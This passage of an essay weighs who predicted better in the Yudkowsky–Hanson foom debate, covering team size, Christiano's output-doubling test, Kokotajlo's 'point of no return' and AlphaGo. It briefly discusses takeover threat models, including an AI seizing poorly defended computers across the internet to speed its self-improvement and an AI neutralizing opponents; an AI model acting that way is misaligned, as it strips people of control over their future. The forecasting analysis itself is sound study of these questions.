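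The item is even less clear in light of the 2011 transcript, where Yudkowsky described a scenario in which the AI pulls a great deal of information off the internet and absorbs it very quickly. So both men expected AI to learn from human knowledge. Yudkowsky thought programmers would find the right design first and the AI would then absorb the knowledge easily, while Hanson thought the knowledge would account for most of what the machine could do. A language model has a fairly simple design and learns by reading much of the internet, so each man can cite language models in support of his view.

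The last item concerns how many insights separate today's AI from human-level AI. Yudkowsky guessed that about ten major ones remained, and at another point in the debate said that one or two might be enough. Hanson had written in 2008 that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. 1a3orn leans towards Hanson, and mentions that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described GPT-4 as improving on GPT-3 in a hundred small ways.

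But someone could also read "a few insights" as a prediction that a simple design would do many different things, which would count in Yudkowsky's favour. In 2021 he remembered his position that way, though 1a3orn searched the book for his "Car Design Cortex" argument and couldn't find it. He did write in 2008 that an AI could hardly match people at something like biology research unless it had a whole mind that could learn many other jobs too. That is a prediction about breadth, which a very complicated machine could fulfil as well as a simple one.

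### The verdict and the objections

1a3orn gives Hanson a slight edge, with a range from a draw to a large win for him. 1a3orn also sees support for Hanson's argument that people should rely on theories that have already made successful predictions, because a story fitted to the past is easily mistaken for a real explanation. Yudkowsky's views on computing power, which came partly from his reading of human evolution, mostly failed, while Hanson's use of ordinary economics mostly succeeded on convergence and sharing. The lesson is plausible, but the sample is tiny, and Hanson's worst miss came from trusting Lenat's theory of AI.

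A year before the audit, Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, also judged that Hanson's side of the debate fitted the past decade better. He was answering a different question, which was whether people should give extra weight to Yudkowsky's near-certainty that AI will kill everyone. He acknowledged choosing examples that made Yudkowsky look bad, including his 1999 guess that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. Garfinkel also conceded that some of Yudkowsky's other views in the debate were more reasonable than Hanson's.

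Garfinkel's main complaint about the debate was that Yudkowsky had made an extreme prediction for weak reasons. One reason was that a person's genome takes up less than a gigabyte, so the design of a brain can't be very complicated. Garfinkel was willing to suppose that 10 million lines of code would be enough for a system with human abilities, but he pointed out that getting enough computing power could still be the main obstacle to building one. This seems right, and it makes the size of the genome poor evidence for a sudden takeoff.

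Ngo objected that the post was unfair to people who have original ideas. He argued that most researchers without a mixed record have never made a big claim that could fail, and that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for breaking new ground. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought people should correct for this and keep paying attention to his worldview. Garfinkel replied that someone can be an unusually innovative thinker without having probabilities that others should adopt.

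Another participant showed why the difference matters. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, then preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters in the long run in only one future out of 10,000. If the figure is below 50%, preventing the pandemic matters in more than half of them. Garfinkel later wrote that in a second version of his post, he would either drop his overall claim about deference or defend it more explicitly.

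Ngo's point is a reason to credit Yudkowsky as a source of ideas, but it does little to show who predicted better in 2008, since Hanson made big claims too.

One commenter challenged 1a3orn's verdict more directly. The commenter credited Yudkowsky with short timelines and very general AI, which the five easy items leave out, and Hanson with the importance of computing power, massive investment, and large projects that sell their output to the world. The commenter thought one man had been basically right and the other badly wrong on each of these points, though nothing was literally settled.

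The book gives little support for crediting Yudkowsky with predicting short timelines, because he says in it that neither he nor Hanson knows which decade AI will arrive in. Hanson's late dates count against him, but Yudkowsky didn't commit himself to early ones. Yudkowsky has a stronger claim to have been right about generality. In 2008 he wrote that he did not expect a population of narrow AIs that could match a person only by working together, and the leading systems today are broad. He said Hanson did expect this, but warned that he might have misunderstood him.

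Later reviewers of the audit were also divided. One said that several of its readings of the current evidence were mistaken, but still thought the exercise valuable. Another distinguished the forecaster's skill of predicting the future from the astrologer's skill of writing things that people will later interpret as correct. This reviewer suggested that a prediction may have been astrology if people still seriously disagree about it after its time has passed.

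### How the count changes

Even if everyone accepts each individual judgment, the overall result depends on how the items are counted and weighted. If the five easy items have equal weight, Hanson wins 3 to 2. But 1a3orn says that the item about spreading improvements mirrors the one about trading learned content, and that both depend heavily on whether AI designs converge. If those two count as one item, the score is 2 to 2. If generality then counts as a point for Yudkowsky, he wins 3 to 2. 1a3orn also thinks it would be odd not to give computing power a little more weight than Cyc, and counting it twice ties the score again.

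| Way of counting | Hanson | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Five easy items, equal weights | 3 | 2 |
| The two sharing items merged | 2 | 2 |
| Sharing merged, generality added | 2 | 3 |
| Sharing merged, generality added, computing power counted twice | 3 | 3 |

Counting wins is a crude method because it treats a narrow miss like a terrible one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Hanson gave a 45% chance to AI arriving before emulations and Yudkowsky gave it 80%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.8, so if AI does come first, Yudkowsky gains about 0.8 bits. Suppose also that Hanson gave a 60% chance to a decade in which progress depended on vast increases in computing power, and Yudkowsky gave it 10%. The ratio is 6, and Hanson gains about 2.6 bits, more than he would lose on three items like emulations. Different guesses would give different totals, and the two men left no probabilities to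 check the guesses against. Hanson described the same problem when he was talking about Kurzweil.

### Which predictions bear on foom?

Some of these items, such as emulations, have little to do with whether one AI would leave the rest of the world behind. When someone at Jane Street asked whether brains running twenty times faster would cause a local foom, Hanson said they wouldn't if every team could run them equally cheaply. So even if emulations had come first, the two men would still have disagreed about whether one team would get far ahead. Cyc is only slightly more relevant. Hanson thought its success would have made a foom less plausible, because it would have shown that knowledge matters more than clever design. But its failure mostly shows that writing the knowledge in by hand doesn't work.

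The sharing items matter more. If rivals can quickly adopt an improvement, the project that made it will find it harder to pull away. But Yudkowsky had considered that he might be wrong about this. He wrote that even if AIs could trade everything they learned and every improvement to their code, biological humans still couldn't use most of it, and an economy of AIs would leave them behind. His poor record on sharing therefore weakens the case for one dominant AI much more than the case for a runaway.

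The need for computing power counts against foom, since a project that needs enormous numbers of chips is slower to expand and easier for outsiders to notice. But a sudden increase in computing power could also help cause foom. Yudkowsky described an AI that is improving itself too slowly to matter, and then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet or rents a much larger cluster. He supposed that ten thousand times the computing power might make it improve only ten times faster, and thought this could still push it into explosive growth. If computing power matters more than he believed, the AI would gain more from the extra hardware, though an AI that already runs on a huge amount of hardware would have less left to gain.

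In his 2011 summary, Hanson said the key issue was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. If there are several big ones, a team that finds the first might build an AI that is better at finding the next than all its rivals combined, but no team gets that far ahead if nearly all of them are small. This is one of the two items that 1a3orn couldn't confidently judge.

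Yudkowsky also made predictions about the path to foom that are not among the seven items. He thought that self-improvement would either peter out quickly or explode, because steady growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. One of the outcomes he listed as allowed by his theory was that programmers who only partly understand intelligence build a mind that does many tasks well but can't redesign itself. Researchers keep working on it, so it improves fairly smoothly, perhaps as far as average human ability, and it may already be using huge amounts of hardware. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely, and wrote that it "would count as a hit against me to some degree".

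That is a good description of the language models of the early 2020s. Yudkowsky agreed in advance that this outcome would count against his theory, but he never said how unlikely he thought it was, so nobody can work out how much it counts. In the same post he ruled out a further outcome, in which programmers push such a mind past the level of a very smart human and it keeps improving smoothly, without an intelligence explosion. If that happens, his theory will have failed on its main point.

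## Why are vague and conditional predictions so hard to score?

Most claims about foom are hard to score because they are either vague or conditional. If a claim is vague, people can agree about everything that happened and still disagree about whether somebody predicted it. Yudkowsky's promise to count one outcome against himself "to some degree," for example, is hard to hold him to. Conditional claims describe what follows once some trigger occurs, so nobody can score them until it does.

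*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a definition of foom from the 2008 debate that is both vague and conditional. Yudkowsky expected a fast, local increase in capability "at some point in the development of Artificial Intelligence". "Fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and the resulting AI would be far smarter than anything else around. This specifies how long the jump would take but not when it would happen, so fifty years without a foom wouldn't refute the claim.

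### How small is a small group?

As the reprinted transcript of his Jane Street debate with Hanson begins, Yudkowsky says he has forgotten the exact wording of the question. He describes it as whether "a very small nucleus" will control all the resources or a large fraction of society will take part, then shortens the options to "highly centralized" and "highly decentralized". Hanson says there must be a cutoff somewhere between them, and Yudkowsky proposes the agricultural revolution, then withdraws the suggestion. His own picture is "a brain in a box in a basement". A programming team much like those of the time would find some deep new insights, work on them in private and build an AI smart enough to reprogram itself, but he doesn't say how many people the team would have.

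In May 2022 people argued about whether this prediction had already failed. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) criticized Yudkowsky for implying that he had a good forecasting record. Christiano wrote in the comments that AI projects had grown to billion-dollar scale, and that nine people taking over the world with AI looked even less likely than in 2008. He thought the question was now whether a $10 trillion company could suddenly grow to $300 trillion, the figure he used for "as big as the world".

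A commenter named Habryka disagreed, and thought OpenAI had perhaps 30 people when it released GPT-2 and 60 when it released GPT-3, and that nine well-chosen ones could have made 80% as much progress. Training a leading model cost only around $10 million, which a ten-person team could raise. Christiano replied that fewer than ten people had made GPT-2, and probably fewer than ten had made GPT-3, depending on how one counts infrastructure work, but that neither model came anywhere near taking over the world. Their figures for GPT-3 don't conflict, because Habryka counted everyone at OpenAI and Christiano counted only the people who made the model. But the prediction didn't specify which group had to be small.

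Ten months later, another commenter, Zack M. Davis, counted 290 names on the list of contributors to GPT-4, some of whom worked on things like legal questions. Habryka accepted this as counterevidence and had already become more doubtful about small teams, but still expected many small groups to be less than a year behind the leaders. This concession was about who builds the leading models today, while Yudkowsky's claim was about who will build the first AI that can improve itself without help.

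It also isn't obvious that 290 people is a large group. At Jane Street, Hanson described the scenario he doubted as one in which something small "on even a town scale" outgrows the whole world. A group of 290 is tiny by that standard, though large for a project run from a basement. Christiano said that the prediction wasn't settled, although the trend was clear. In a later forum discussion, one writer said that Christiano had called it a failed prediction. After someone objected, the writer changed this to say that Christiano had cited it as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgment.

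The cutoff for a "small" team can decide who wins. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that Yudkowsky's view gave a 50% chance that fewer than 50 people would build the leading model of 2023 and an 80% chance that fewer than 1,000 would, while Hanson's view gave 20% and 50%. If "small" means fewer than 50, a team of 290 makes the prediction false. Yudkowsky's view gave that failure a 50% chance and Hanson's gave it 80%, so the odds shift towards Hanson by a factor of 1.6. If "small" means fewer than 1,000, the prediction came true, and the odds shift towards Yudkowsky by the same factor. But both views gave a 30% chance to a team of between 50 and 1,000, so with all the probabilities written down in advance, a team of 290 would favor neither man.

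### UberTool and the few insights

At the start of the 2008 debate, Hanson tried to make the dispute concrete by imagining a company called UberTool that finds a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. It spends millions developing them, keeps the main improvements to itself, and stays hidden until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working, and why a small team's self-improving AI should be more plausible.

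Hanson's real-life comparison was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding a few years later and broke up. In *Friendly Teams*, Hanson doubts that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had time-travelled to see modern tools, because he would still have lacked the thousands of small insights that make such tools work well.

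UberTool came up again in the 2022 argument. Habryka suggested that a team with exclusive access to a better version of Codex, OpenAI's coding model, might outperform other software teams by three to five times, and then use this advantage to improve its AI further. Christiano answered that a team made three times as productive by Codex was more like what Hanson had been talking about. He also thought three times was unrealistically high, and pointed out that companies were selling these tools to everyone instead of keeping them for internal use.

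Habryka had already granted that this was much less sharp than what Yudkowsky described. The team does resemble UberTool in using its tools to make better tools and not sharing them, but being three times as good at programming is very far from dominating most industries. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky said how big an advantage a successful software company would need to count as an UberTool, so people can disagree about whether a threefold gain is enough.

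"A few insights" has the same problem. When Yudkowsky asked at Jane Street why anyone should think intelligence requires a thousand separate insights, Hanson said that innovation usually involves "a few good ideas and then lots and lots of detail worked out". Yudkowsky could have agreed with that. They disagreed about how much of an AI's power would come from the ideas and how much from the detail. Yudkowsky offered Judea Pearl's work on causality as an example of one insight and asked how many more of that size were needed, but people can't easily measure other discoveries against it.

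This made GPT-4 hard to score. 1a3orn had leaned towards Hanson partly because OpenAI's chief described the model as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3. A commenter objected that the main difference was more computing power and the engineering needed to use it. The commenter expected that within two or three years somebody would match GPT-4 with very simple code, containing at most two concrete insights that GPT-3 lacked. The reply listed several things the 2008 argument might have been about. Hanson looked right if the question was whether many people spread over time and space would contribute the improvements. Yudkowsky looked better if the question was whether the finished AI would have an elegant design, but judging that would require a definition of "elegant".

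### Waiting for the trigger

A definition would help less with the conditional claims. The forum participant who was mildly surprised by smooth progress said that nobody had expected foom before AI was good enough to do AI research, and that they didn't really know anyone who had made strong predictions about how smooth progress would be until then. If that's right, smooth progress since 2020 hasn't contradicted anything the fast camp said.

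This is a legitimate defence. An engineer who says that a bridge will collapse under 100 tonnes isn't wrong because it held up under 50. But the engineer has given a specific weight, and "good enough to do AI research" isn't a specific threshold. The participant's opponent replied that AI was already doing AI research, since it helped design chips, wrote code and generated training data. The participant agreed that a tiny bit of this was happening, but thought that the chip results were overstated, that writing code was a poor proxy for research, and that generating data was a narrow case. The opponent found it hard to imagine that an intelligence explosion would suddenly begin when AI went from doing 99.99% of the work to doing all of it.

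Unless both sides agree in advance on how much AI research must be automated to trigger an explosion, someone who believes in foom can raise the threshold each time AI takes over more of the research without one. A gradualist can make the opposite mistake and declare that the threshold has been reached when AI has only begun to help.

The defence also fits some members of the fast camp better than Yudkowsky, who did make a claim about the earlier path. In 2008 he wrote that smooth improvement of a partly understood mind up to average human ability would count against him. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, as a system that added very little to earlier AI technology but still broke the trend in Go performance. This suggests that he expected some similar surprises before takeoff. But he also guaranteed that, after any fast takeoff, people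 could look back and find earlier systems that seemed to lead up to it, so the existence of such systems isn't evidence against him.

### What is smooth progress worth?

The more strongly the fast view predicted something else, the more smooth progress should count against it. Suppose smooth progress up to now had a 60% chance under the fast view and a 90% chance under the gradual view. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, or about 0.6 bits of evidence, so a reader who started with even odds should now give the gradual view a 60% probability.

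Now suppose the fast view implies nothing about the period before AI can do AI research. People who hold it will then base their expectations for that period on something else, such as the fact that most technologies improve fairly steadily. If they put the chance of smooth progress at 85%, seeing smooth progress raises the odds on the gradual view only to 1.06 to 1. If they put it at 90%, the odds don't change.

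The participant's mild surprise suggests that at least one believer in fast takeoff was not 90% confident. But they reported it afterwards, and we can't infer from it what probability they would have given beforehand, let alone what Yudkowsky would have given.

Gradualists have a good reply: if a theory allows any path before the explosion, no path can count as evidence for it either. If the chance of smooth progress was 60% on the fast view and 90% on the gradual view, the chance of a big jump was 40% and 10%. A jump would have multiplied the odds on the fast view by 4, and anyone who would have accepted that gain has to accept the smaller loss when no jump comes. Those who say their theory made no prediction, and that they expected smooth progress as much as the gradualists did, must also have expected a jump just as little, so a jump wouldn't have supported their theory. People who dismiss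 smooth curves as irrelevant to foom therefore can't cite the next sudden leap on a benchmark as a sign that foom is coming.

But the rejoinder applies to only one question at a time. Yudkowsky can make no prediction about smoothness and still earn credit against Hanson for the breadth of GPT-3, because they had different expectations about breadth. And if the fast view made no prediction about smoothness, then smooth progress isn't evidence for gradualism over the fast view, however confidently gradualists predicted it. It is evidence only against people who expected jumps or expected AI to stall. The fast view would remain as likely as its original arguments made it, which is not very likely for someone who found those arguments weak.

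### Christiano's output test

The gradualists' best-known prediction is also conditional, but it contains numbers. Christiano proposed in 2018 that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling, and so on. Output that doubles in *n* years at a steady rate grows by 2^(1/*n*) − 1 each year.

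| Time for output to double | Steady growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

One early reader took the prediction to be true by definition, since any year in which output doubles is part of some four-year period in which it at least doubles, as long as the economy doesn't shrink. The prediction is informative only if "complete" means that the four years have to end before the one year begins.

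The part about eight-year and two-year doublings matters too, because output can double over four years without growing by 19% every year. Suppose it grows by 3% a year for three years, then by 84%, then by 100%. The first four years multiply output by about 2.01, so on annual figures a four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling, though hardly anyone would call this takeoff slow. This economy fails the fuller version of the test, because output more than doubles over the last two years with no eight-year doubling before them.

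The test is stricter than the name "slow takeoff" suggests, but most of history fits it. Kokotajlo checked historical estimates of world output for any doubling that did not follow an earlier doubling over a period four times as long. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without ever having doubled within 4,000 years before, and the same thing probably happened around the beginning of farming, although the records are very sparse. The Industrial Revolution was not an exception. So Christiano expects AI to follow a pattern that has held for about 5,000 years, but world output has doubled only a limited number of times in that period.

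Yudkowsky disliked how Christiano phrased the test but was willing to be judged by it. He was happy to argue that no four-year doubling will come before the first one-year doubling, as long as an AI that consumes the solar system within days counts as the one-year doubling. This was because he expected regulation and reluctance to keep weaker AI from having such a large effect. An AI that could drive cars couldn't get them onto the roads unless it could also manipulate bureaucrats. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would achieve little, because design no longer delays vaccines.

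So the two men disagree about something measurable. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano gives fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Suppose someone in the fast camp gives it 95%. If takeoff is fast by this test, the odds shift towards that person by a factor of about 2.9. If it is slow, they shift towards Christiano by a factor of about 13, because he gave that outcome about a 67% chance and his opponent gave it 5%.

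Neither side can claim any of this yet, because the test depends on which of two events comes first, and neither has happened. Until one does, ordinary growth doesn't favor either man, since both expect it. Still, one commentator announced that the world was already in the early stages of slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. Another replied that recent progress made fast takeoff more likely, because if superintelligence is only a few years away, weaker systems won't have time to double the economy first.

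The reply is sound if superintelligence is that close, but that is another prediction. Kokotajlo once wrote that if human-level AI arrived in 2030, then on Christiano's view world output should double from 2025 to 2028 and double again in 2029. He believed Christiano agreed that takeoff would probably be fast if AI arrived within ten years. Each year of ordinary growth therefore makes it harder to believe that takeoff will be both slow and very early, without showing which of the two beliefs to give up.

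### Does output measure the right thing?

A gradual improvement in AI could also fail Christiano's test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. If the AI part starts tiny and grows much faster than the rest, it has little effect on total output until shortly before it dominates the economy.

Suppose, for example, that the AI part of the economy multiplies by the same factor every year while everything else grows by 3%. If the factor is 3, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI makes up about half of the economy, and output has already more than doubled over the previous four years. If the factor is 4, the first one-year doubling begins when AI makes up about a third of the economy, and output has risen by only about 67% over the previous four years. This second takeoff would count as fast under the test, even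 though the AI part grew at a constant rate.

Output is also hard to measure. One commenter imagined that AI makes half of the goods in a standard basket much cheaper while the prices of the other half hardly change. If the first half becomes ten times cheaper, the price of the whole basket falls by about 45%. If it becomes ten thousand times cheaper, the basket's price still falls by only about 50%. The second change could transform the world far more, but output figures would be almost the same in both cases.

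Kokotajlo's main objection is that the most important events may happen before economic output changes at all. He cares about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Better AI would cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but the two might require different abilities and take different amounts of time. An AI could neutralize its opponents long before companies have installed enough robots to change the growth of the world economy.

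Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. Christiano had once described slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo replied that much of the world had already lost control of its future by the time the Industrial Revolution came, though he acknowledged that the analogy was far from perfect.

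He also described how the test could go wrong in each direction. In one story, companies build many profitable AI systems and everyone is alarmed well in advance, but new technology takes years to spread through the economy. By the time it does, far more powerful AI exists, and growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year. This counts as fast under the test, even though people had plenty of warning. In the other story, a government takes over the country's major computing centres and suddenly creates a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thinking. The AI soon defeats its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. Output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the test would classify the change as slow despite the sudden shift in power.

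Christiano was not convinced when he and Kokotajlo discussed it. He still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return, partly because companies could develop AI products much faster than earlier technologies and deploy them before much better versions existed. Kokotajlo found this helpful but didn't significantly change his mind. He admitted that his arguments weren't conclusive and that the point of no return could come years after growth sped up.

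The objection is a good reason for people preparing for dangerous AI not to wait for the growth figures. It is less of a reason to stop using the test to score Christiano, because he predicted that weaker AI would transform the world first, and he would be wrong if output stayed on trend until the end. Kokotajlo preferred to define slow takeoff by things like how much warning people get before the point of no return. He conceded that this definition lacks precise resolution criteria, but thought it better to try to make a definition that captures what matters more precise than to accept a precise one that doesn't. That would be difficult, because he expected the point of no return to be an extended period in which people gradually lose influence, and those living through it might not agree that it had begun.

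## How can one event be claimed by both sides afterwards?

Two people can watch the same event and both take it as confirming what they already thought. AlphaGo is the best-documented example in this dispute, because Yudkowsky and Hanson both wrote about it at the time.

DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search through possible continuations, and it first learned to predict moves from a large database of human games. AlphaGo Zero, which followed in October 2017, had a single network and learned from no human games. It reached superhuman strength after three days of playing against itself.

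### One program, several lessons

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, claimed the result for his side while the match was still going on. He wrote that everything about AlphaGo matched the "local" model from the 2008 debate. One company had a big insight and jumped far ahead of everyone else. As far as he knew, DeepMind hadn't worked with any of the firms that sold Go programs, and it had reused little of the detailed work behind the best open-source ones. Yudkowsky had pointed out in 2008 that AI companies didn't trade modules, and he recalled Hanson replying that this would change as AI improved. He wrote that AI had since improved and DeepMind still hadn't needed to trade.

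Hanson didn't dispute these facts, but replied that a small, secretive team can often make a big advance in one product, while a nation's economy grows steadily because it adds up the work of many teams. A Go program is more like a single product, but a human-level AI would need a range of skills more like a nation's. So AlphaGo wasn't clearly unusual, even if a small team had made it in one leap. He invited his opponents to collect data on many software projects and show that some kind of AI innovation comes in larger and more general lumps than usual.

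A reader offered such data from a program that had recently beaten the best human player of the board game Arimaa. The program had gained about 400 points of playing strength in a year. A couple of changes added 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35 each, and many small changes added the rest. This seems to fit Hanson's view, but the data comes from only one program.

One participant in the forum thread *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* drew a different lesson, taking the recent successes of neural networks as a sign that Yudkowsky had probably been wrong to bet against them.

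The two men had much the same argument again in 2017. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky emphasized that AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. He understood Hanson to be arguing that this kind of accumulated knowledge would prevent an AI from improving rapidly in many fields at once. He also pointed out that Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far beyond any human in two years, without improving themselves. He called this "an element of evidence" for his position. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a blunter summary of his, that the situation looked "nothing like the Hansonian hypothesis".

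Hanson answered that computer scientists had long used simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He counted AlphaGo Zero as another, and said he had never meant to suggest that nobody would find more. He had claimed that matching people across the whole economy would take complicated combinations of tools. When a reader pressed him, he said the news amounted to the difference between having *N* such tools and *N* + 1.

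Hanson held a similar view before AlphaGo Zero, so he didn't invent this reply to explain it away. Open Philanthropy's (2016) notes of a conversation with him in April 2016 record that he thought the brain was made of many different modules, and that the more modules a system has, the less it gains from improving any one of them. He therefore doubted that a few more innovations would be enough for human-level AI.

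### What odds had they given?

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson seems to have published a probability for anything like AlphaGo before it happened. Yudkowsky later wrote that he wouldn't have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress, because events had turned out even further from Hanson's view than his own view was. He later defended his record on GPT-3 in the same way.

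The defence works only if AlphaGo should have surprised Hanson even more. Nobody wrote down how likely AlphaGo was under his view, so each side can use its own estimate.

Much of the disagreement is about how to describe what happened. AlphaGo Zero was a narrow tool that improved quickly, which both views could easily have allowed for. It was also a simple program that outdid centuries of human learning, which sounds much more like Yudkowsky's theory. A fair comparison has to include both descriptions.

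Suppose, with invented numbers, that a superhuman Go program in the 2010s had a 30% chance on either view, and that the chance of such a program needing no human games was 50% on Yudkowsky's view and 25% on Hanson's. A superhuman program that needed no human games then had a 15% chance on Yudkowsky's view and 7.5% on Hanson's, so its arrival doubles the odds of Yudkowsky's view relative to Hanson's. Hanson is right that fast progress in a narrow field is no evidence against him, but he would still have to explain why the program needed no human games.

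One reader thought that AlphaGo Zero was weak evidence for Yudkowsky and that Hanson was treating it as no evidence. That seems right. Hanson had said in general terms that knowledge mattered more than design, and someone who believed him in 2008 would probably have expected a champion Go program to need human games. But Go has fixed rules and lets a program practise against itself endlessly, which few jobs do. 1a3orn points out in the audit that DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players can't see everything, did need human games to get started.

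Yudkowsky expected this objection. He noted that people had still needed centuries to learn Go, and suggested that Hanson's side write down its new assumption that the real world contains facts even a very fast AI can't learn quickly, so that everyone could watch for evidence against it. This was a good suggestion, because an assumption written down in 2017 can be tested against later evidence.

A reader who leaned towards Hanson did something similar in a comment, naming two things that would move them strongly towards Yudkowsky: a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, and a long period in which AI systems became more capable without becoming more complex. GPT-3 was largely a much bigger GPT-2, so anyone who agreed with that comment in 2017 should have moved some way towards Yudkowsky in 2020.

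### A forecast from memory

AlphaGo came up again in the argument between Yudkowsky and the gradualists, where its importance depends on how surprising it was. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee, and that he hadn't disagreed at the time.

On 8 March 2016, the day before the first game, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, and Metaculus, a similar site, gave it 64%. The surprise of an event with probability *p* is log₂(1/*p*) bits, so AlphaGo's victory was worth about 2.3 bits of surprise at 20%, but only 0.6 bits at 65%.

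Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only superforecasters, while these sites included everyone who took part. He linked to a comment by one superforecaster, but said he might be misremembering that he had read it at the time. A fairly large group on Metaculus had chosen 20%, but more than four fifths of the forecasters there had chosen a higher figure.

Another participant thought the mistake didn't matter much, because forecasts had still risen from around 20% to around 90%, even if the cause was the victory over Fan Hui, which DeepMind announced in January 2016, and not the match against Lee. There is some independent support for this in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he wrote that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the usual rate.

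But the Metaculus question covered only 2016, and a person can expect a breakthrough soon while doubting it will come in a particular year. Google and Facebook were also known to be investing in Go by late 2015, which may have changed what well-informed people expected. AlphaGo's win was a big surprise to someone going by Bostrom's trend, but a mild one to someone reading the forecasts just before the match. A claim that it was a shock is therefore incomplete without the date of the expectations it upset.

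### The curve that turns up later

Yudkowsky complained that gradualists could always explain such surprises away by going back and finding a measure on which progress was smooth. He said there will be one "when the world ends too". If so, the fact that somebody can find a smooth curve afterwards should not reassure people who have to act before the event.

Christiano's account of AlphaGo is open to the complaint that he already knew about the jump he was explaining. In a discussion with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra in September 2021, he said that Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump, and that rapid progress had been possible because people had previously invested so little in Go. Playing strength might therefore jump sharply when plotted by year, but would rise much more smoothly when plotted against money spent.

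If he is right that jumps happen where people have invested little, they should be rare in fields where companies spend heavily and compete hard. One reader suggested that Yudkowsky could accept this and still be right. Companies might compete to build a shallow but profitable kind of AI while hardly anyone works on a deeper kind that earns little until it is nearly finished. The deeper kind could then improve as suddenly as Go programs did.

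Choosing the measure afterwards makes it easy to find one that supports the gradual view. Suppose there are 20 plausible ways to measure progress in some field, and on Yudkowsky's view each has only a 30% chance of staying smooth. If they are independent, the chance that at least one stays smooth is 1 − 0.7²⁰, or more than 99.9%, so finding one afterwards is almost no evidence against him. But if a gradualist names one measure in advance and gives it an 80% chance of staying smooth, a smooth result multiplies the odds of the gradual view against Yudkowsky's by 80/30, or about 2.7.

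Christiano made essentially this reply. If Yudkowsky thought some measure would always turn out smooth but nobody could tell in advance which one, he should expect many of the measures people could name today to jump. A gradualist would be more confident than Yudkowsky in any particular measure that looked likely to stay smooth. So the two did disagree about the near future, and they could find out who was right by naming some measures and seeing whether they jumped.

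People who look for jumps have the same problem. If each of the 20 measures has a 10% chance of jumping even if the gradual view is right, the chance that at least one jumps is about 88%. Real measures tend to move together, so the true figures would be less extreme. But Yudkowsky could choose AlphaGo from several years of AI research, and it stood out because it was so sudden. One striking jump, like one smooth curve, is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

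### The missing passage

People agree on what happened with AlphaGo but disagree about what the theories implied. Yudkowsky's claim about GPT-3 has a different problem, because it depends on the "Car Design Cortex" argument, which he remembered in 2021 but may not have made in the 2008 debate. 1a3orn searched the text of the debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" without finding the argument, and nobody seems to have produced the passage in the discussion that followed.

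*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which the book reprints, contains a somewhat similar argument. Yudkowsky writes that people have produced all of their technology, however advanced, with essentially the same brain, including the same visual cortex. This fits well with the argument he remembered, but he was using it to discuss how quickly intelligence produces results, not to predict that one simple program would learn many kinds of task.

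He may have made the car argument elsewhere, since the book doesn't include everything the two men said to each other. Even if the exact words turned up, they would be clearer evidence that he predicted general minds were possible than that he predicted a design as simple as GPT-3's would work.

Yudkowsky's claim that Hanson didn't expect anything like GPT-3 would be stronger if it rested on quotations from Hanson, which don't depend on anyone's memory. In the comments on Jotto999's essay about forecasting records, Zack M. Davis cites Hanson's prediction that AIs able to read and use Cyc's database would be feasible well before AIs able to read and use ordinary human writing. Hanson also called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Language models have falsified the first statement and made the second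 look much less plausible.

Christiano, commenting on the same essay, also thought Yudkowsky looked unusually good on whether AI would need separate engineering for each field, but he didn't think this gave Yudkowsky a clear win in the whole debate. Yudkowsky may therefore have remembered the broad outline correctly even though the passage is missing, but readers still need to see what he wrote to judge how much credit he deserves.

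### Can a theory earn trust in advance?

Hanson's rule of relying only on theories that have already made successful predictions was meant to keep both sides from claiming the same event, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that the rule holds up pretty well. One way to test it is to ask what reasoning produced each prediction, and whether that kind of reasoning had predicted anything before.

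| Prediction | Where it came from | Had it been tested? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
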